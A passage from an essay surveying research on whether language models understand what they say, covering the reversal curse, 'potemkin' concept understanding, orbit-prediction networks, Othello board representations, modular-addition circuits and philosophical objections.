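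The problem has not gone away. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, still lists it as a fundamental failure. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that ordinary next-word training still gives results near 0% on reversed facts. They then tried masked training, which hides some of the words in a passage and requires the network to restore them. The table shows how often two kinds of network answered reversed questions correctly:

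| Kind of fact | Network that reads in both directions | Ordinary language model with masked training added | Either, if the training never hid the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial relations | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column explains the improvement. The networks could answer the reversed question only if their training had sometimes required them to produce the first name when given the second. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity for each fact and its reverse. The patterns were very different, and in the ordinary language model a simple probe could not tell a fact and its reverse apart from a pair of unrelated facts. They conclude that the networks probably store two entries rather than one fact that can be read either way, although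 they did not rule out a more complicated connection between the entries.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, also raised a small model's success rate from near zero to 50% by changing the training data. All these experiments show that the weakness persists in the standard method of training, but they used models far smaller than current chatbots, so they don't show how often a user would meet it. The Tom Cruise question is no longer a good check, because so many texts have discussed it since 2023 that a model may have learned the answer in both directions.

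One objection is that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B", as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. If the 22:10 is a slow train, it does not follow that every slow train is the 22:10. This matters for badly designed tests, but Berglund and colleagues intended each of their descriptions to fit exactly one person.

A more serious objection is that the test measures recall. When Berglund and colleagues put "A is B" in the model's input, GPT-4 easily inferred "B is A", so it did not lack the logic. The railway's database passes the test easily, because an employee can look up either the time of the last train or which train leaves at 22:10, and both queries find the same row. Since the database understands nothing about trains, passing is poor evidence of understanding. Failure is more informative, because it shows that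 what looks like one piece of knowledge may be a habit of answering one kind of question.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

If someone can explain what a haiku is, we assume she can recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines why this assumption is reasonable for people and whether it is for models.

They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and write f* for the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone, S:

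if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

This is why a short exam can test a whole subject, but only if the test-taker misunderstands things in the ways people do. A model with a non-human misunderstanding could answer every question in S correctly and still have f ≠ f*. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress visitors.

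To look for it, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model tasks on the concepts it had defined correctly:

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 28%, where guessing gives 50% |
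| Generate | Invent a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 40% |

In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then said that they did not rhyme. To measure how common such conflicts are, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked each model which it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, less than 2%. But a model that rarely contradicts itself can still apply concepts badly. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was about as consistent as o3-mini, yet failed 52% of the editing tasks.

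One fair objection is that reciting a definition was never good evidence of understanding, even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore added correctly classified examples to the keystone, but this improved the models' later results only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so a low pass rate is compatible with applying the concept fairly well.

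Some failures may also have more to do with the task than with the concept. Rhymes and syllables depend on sound, but language models receive text as tokens. A deaf reader might understand what a slant rhyme is and still be unsure whether two words form one. This explanation does not work for game theory, which does not depend on sound. The examples of psychological bias came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Behavioural scientists labelled them, and reasonable people could disagree with some of the labels.

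All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now. The argument about keystones doesn't depend on the percentages, and it is a reason to be careful about any exam designed for people, however well the newest model does on it.

### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained their shape with a law that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned Newton's law.

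They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect. The researchers then gave it a little information about something else, the force on each planet, and let it work out the rest. Their idea was that the way a system generalises from a few examples shows what it has learned. According to Newton, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

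F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The network's estimates of the force were poor. Vafa and colleagues used software to search for the formula that best fitted its estimates in each of five samples of solar systems, and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not even include distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it used estimates from a much simpler program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had a collection of rules for particular tasks and no general law.

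A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so one could object that the network had no way to learn it from positions. The researchers addressed much of this problem by giving the network two force values from each solar system in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and again the network did not recover the law.

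A second complaint, that Newton had more to work with than a list of positions, seems stronger to me. He also knew about falling objects, the Moon and the tides, and already had a notion of force. Kepler knew more than the network did and did not find the law either, but nobody says he understood nothing about the planets. The experiment shows that a system can predict very well without having the deeper explanation, but the network may still have had some less general grasp of orbits. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that their method can test only for a structure the researchers have specified in advance.

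They also ran a small test on three chatbots, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model 450 positions and the force at ten of those positions, without telling it that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three models, so this looks like another gap between having a formula and using it. But five solar systems is a very small sample, and the models are now more than a year old.

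### A board that nobody showed the network

Othello is a board game in which a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on nothing but lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", and in 2023 they reported that it nearly always produced legal moves. In one test, they left all games with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, out of the training data. The network still nearly always produced legal moves in those games, so it could not have been repeating games it had memorised.

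Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, retell Li's comparison with a crow. The crow sits outside a window where two friends call out their moves in a board game, and it begins to call out legal moves too. On its perch, the friends find seeds laid out like the current board. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

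The researchers found something similar in the network. Probes could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that much simpler probes worked almost perfectly when they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When both groups altered the internal record of a disc, the network made moves that were legal on the altered board, so its moves depended on the record.

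This is good evidence of an internal model of the board, but it has limits. Nanda and colleagues found that the network seemed to rely on the board less towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough by then. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on Othello, then taught them arbitrary labels for a few positions. A network that relies on a model of the board should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. Their transformer scored 0.70 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and a similar network with no previous Othello training scored 0.71. In another test, networks often reconstructed the board wrongly but still got the right set of legal moves, as if they had kept only the information about the position needed to find those moves.

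However, the same researchers found that training in Othello helped a great deal with some new tasks. When asked which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer that had learned the game was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one that had not. Together, the results suggest that these networks have a real but incomplete record of the board, which they can use for some purposes but not others.

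### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz propose three levels of understanding, each corresponding to something that researchers can look for inside a network:

| Level | What the network connects | Example | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of the same thing | One feature for the Golden Gate Bridge | The network can recognise something in many forms |
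| State of the world | Things and facts about them | The Othello board | The network has a record of how things are, and may update it |
| Principled | Many facts and the rule behind them | A general method of addition | The network can handle cases it has never met |

Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. The feature was most active for that bridge, not for bridges in general. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it *was* the bridge, so this feature affects what the model does, as do the features that mark a name as known or unknown. But a system can recognise the last train under several names and still be wrong about when it leaves.

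The clearest example of the highest level is arithmetic on a circle. A train that leaves at 23:30 and takes 45 minutes arrives at 00:15, because the clock starts again at midnight. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on similar sums, in which the count returns to 0 at 113, so 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised the examples and failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%.

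The researchers worked out what had changed. The network had learned to represent each number a as an angle:

θₐ = 2πka / 113

Here k is a whole number that sets how many times the angle goes round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network did with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(θₐ + θ_b) = cos θₐ cos θ_b − sin θₐ sin θ_b

The network gave each possible answer c a score that was highest when θ_c matched the combined angle. With a single value of k, neighbouring answers get almost the same score, so the network combined five values. The right answer scores well on all five, while the wrong answers' scores tend to cancel out. The network made this transition only when its training also penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a long list of memorised sums.

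Beckmann and Queloz think that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. The circuit does rule out recall. But a pocket calculator also has a general method that works for sums it has never met, and few people would say that it understands addition. Unlike the calculator, the network found its method by itself, but that difference concerns only how it got the ability. On Hills's account, the network lacks most of what understanding requires. It cannot follow or give an explanation of why 55 + 71 = 13.

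In larger models, such circuits work alongside cruder ones. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combined one process that estimated the answer at around 92 with others that worked out its last digit. Another circuit in some models checks whether an argument is logically valid, but processes that respond to the argument's content can override it. The models were therefore less likely to accept a valid argument about apples and institutions than an equally valid one about apples and fruit. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms. They argue that even widespread success cannot show whether a model is using a principle or many shortcuts.

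A 2025 experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that one can partly separate the two. They distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. When they removed the second kind, the model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a document it was given. If the same is true of the model at the station, removing those weights might make it forget 22:40 but leave it able to read 22:10 on the railway's page and work out who will miss the train.

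Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish principles that a model learned in training from the ability to discover a new one on the spot. They cite ARC, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, which were easy for people but usually harder for the models of the time. A high score from a newer model would be evidence that it can discover such rules, but would not show how it does so.

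### New theorems and original research

Original work might seem to avoid the problem of recall, because nobody can memorise an answer that does not exist yet. Beisbart mentions that Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. He also reports OpenAI's 2026 claim that a system of 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. Such a proof would settle one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, but disputes about the discovery remain.

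A correct proof of something new is strong evidence of mathematical competence. It is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person, who could hardly find such a proof without knowing what it was about. A program that tried every possible sequence of logical steps would eventually find many new proofs without any grasp of what a fluid is. No current system works this way, because it would take far too long, so we need to ask how the model narrowed the search. If it can identify which assumption the proof could do without, or use the same idea on a different equation, it has something much closer to the abilities that Hills describes.

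Research also involves deciding whether a result is worth anything. Suppose an AI agent did all the engineering for a project, but experts in the subject rejected its conclusions. The agent would have shown that it can carry out the steps, but we might doubt that it understood their purpose. The rejection alone would not prove a lack of understanding, since experts also reject plenty of work by human researchers who understand their subject.

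### Would people pass?

A test that people also fail cannot show that models lack something people have. The experiments on reversed facts, orbits and concepts did not give people the same tests, so the comparison with people depends mostly on what we already know about them.

Many of us would do badly at some of these tasks. Most people can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards, and a student who has practised translating French words into English may struggle to go the other way. People can usually work out a reversal when they concentrate, but GPT-4 could also do so when the sentence was in its prompt. Probably few people could derive a law of gravity from lists of coordinates. Psychologists have found that people judge arguments partly by how believable the conclusion is, much as the models did with the apples.

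Mancoridis and colleagues make the best case for a real difference. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, such as the rhyme that GPT-4o explained, got wrong and then recognised as wrong. A tired or careless person might make a similar mistake, but we would expect her to correct it when she noticed. Beckmann and Queloz also see a difference, because although they accept that people rely on shortcuts, they say people can override them and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases. A fair comparison would therefore give both people and models a chance to check their work.

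If models and people fail in different ways, equal scores on an exam may not mean the same thing. A student who solves five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad can almost certainly do a great deal of easier mathematics, but we would have to test whether a model with the same score can too.

### Which side do the results help?

Almost all of this evidence matters to a functionalist, who identifies understanding with abilities that arise in the right way. The concept tests are evidence that the models of 2024 understood slant rhyme and dominant strategies less well than their definitions suggested. They are stronger evidence than the platypus test, where a loose generalisation could explain the wrong answer. The Othello board and the circuit for addition are evidence of some understanding, because they are the sort of internal organisation that Block's imaginary look-up machine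 lacks. But a functionalist should also want a model to use the same structure for many purposes, and the Othello results are mixed on that.

The Othello result also bears on Bender and Koller's argument that a system cannot learn meaning from the form of language alone. The network received only the names of moves, yet it formed a usable record of something those names describe. Bender and Koller could reply that a list of moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas a sentence does not determine what its author wanted to communicate. They could add that nothing in the network connects the squares with wooden discs or with anybody's wish to win. This reply seems right, but it leaves them with a narrower claim than the claim that form teaches a system nothing about the things it describes.

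These results do not affect Searle's argument. The man in the Chinese room could do the addition circuit's calculations by hand, multiplying cosines until he arrived at the symbol for 13, without learning that he was adding. People who think understanding requires experience can also accept all of these results, because none of the experiments tested for experience.
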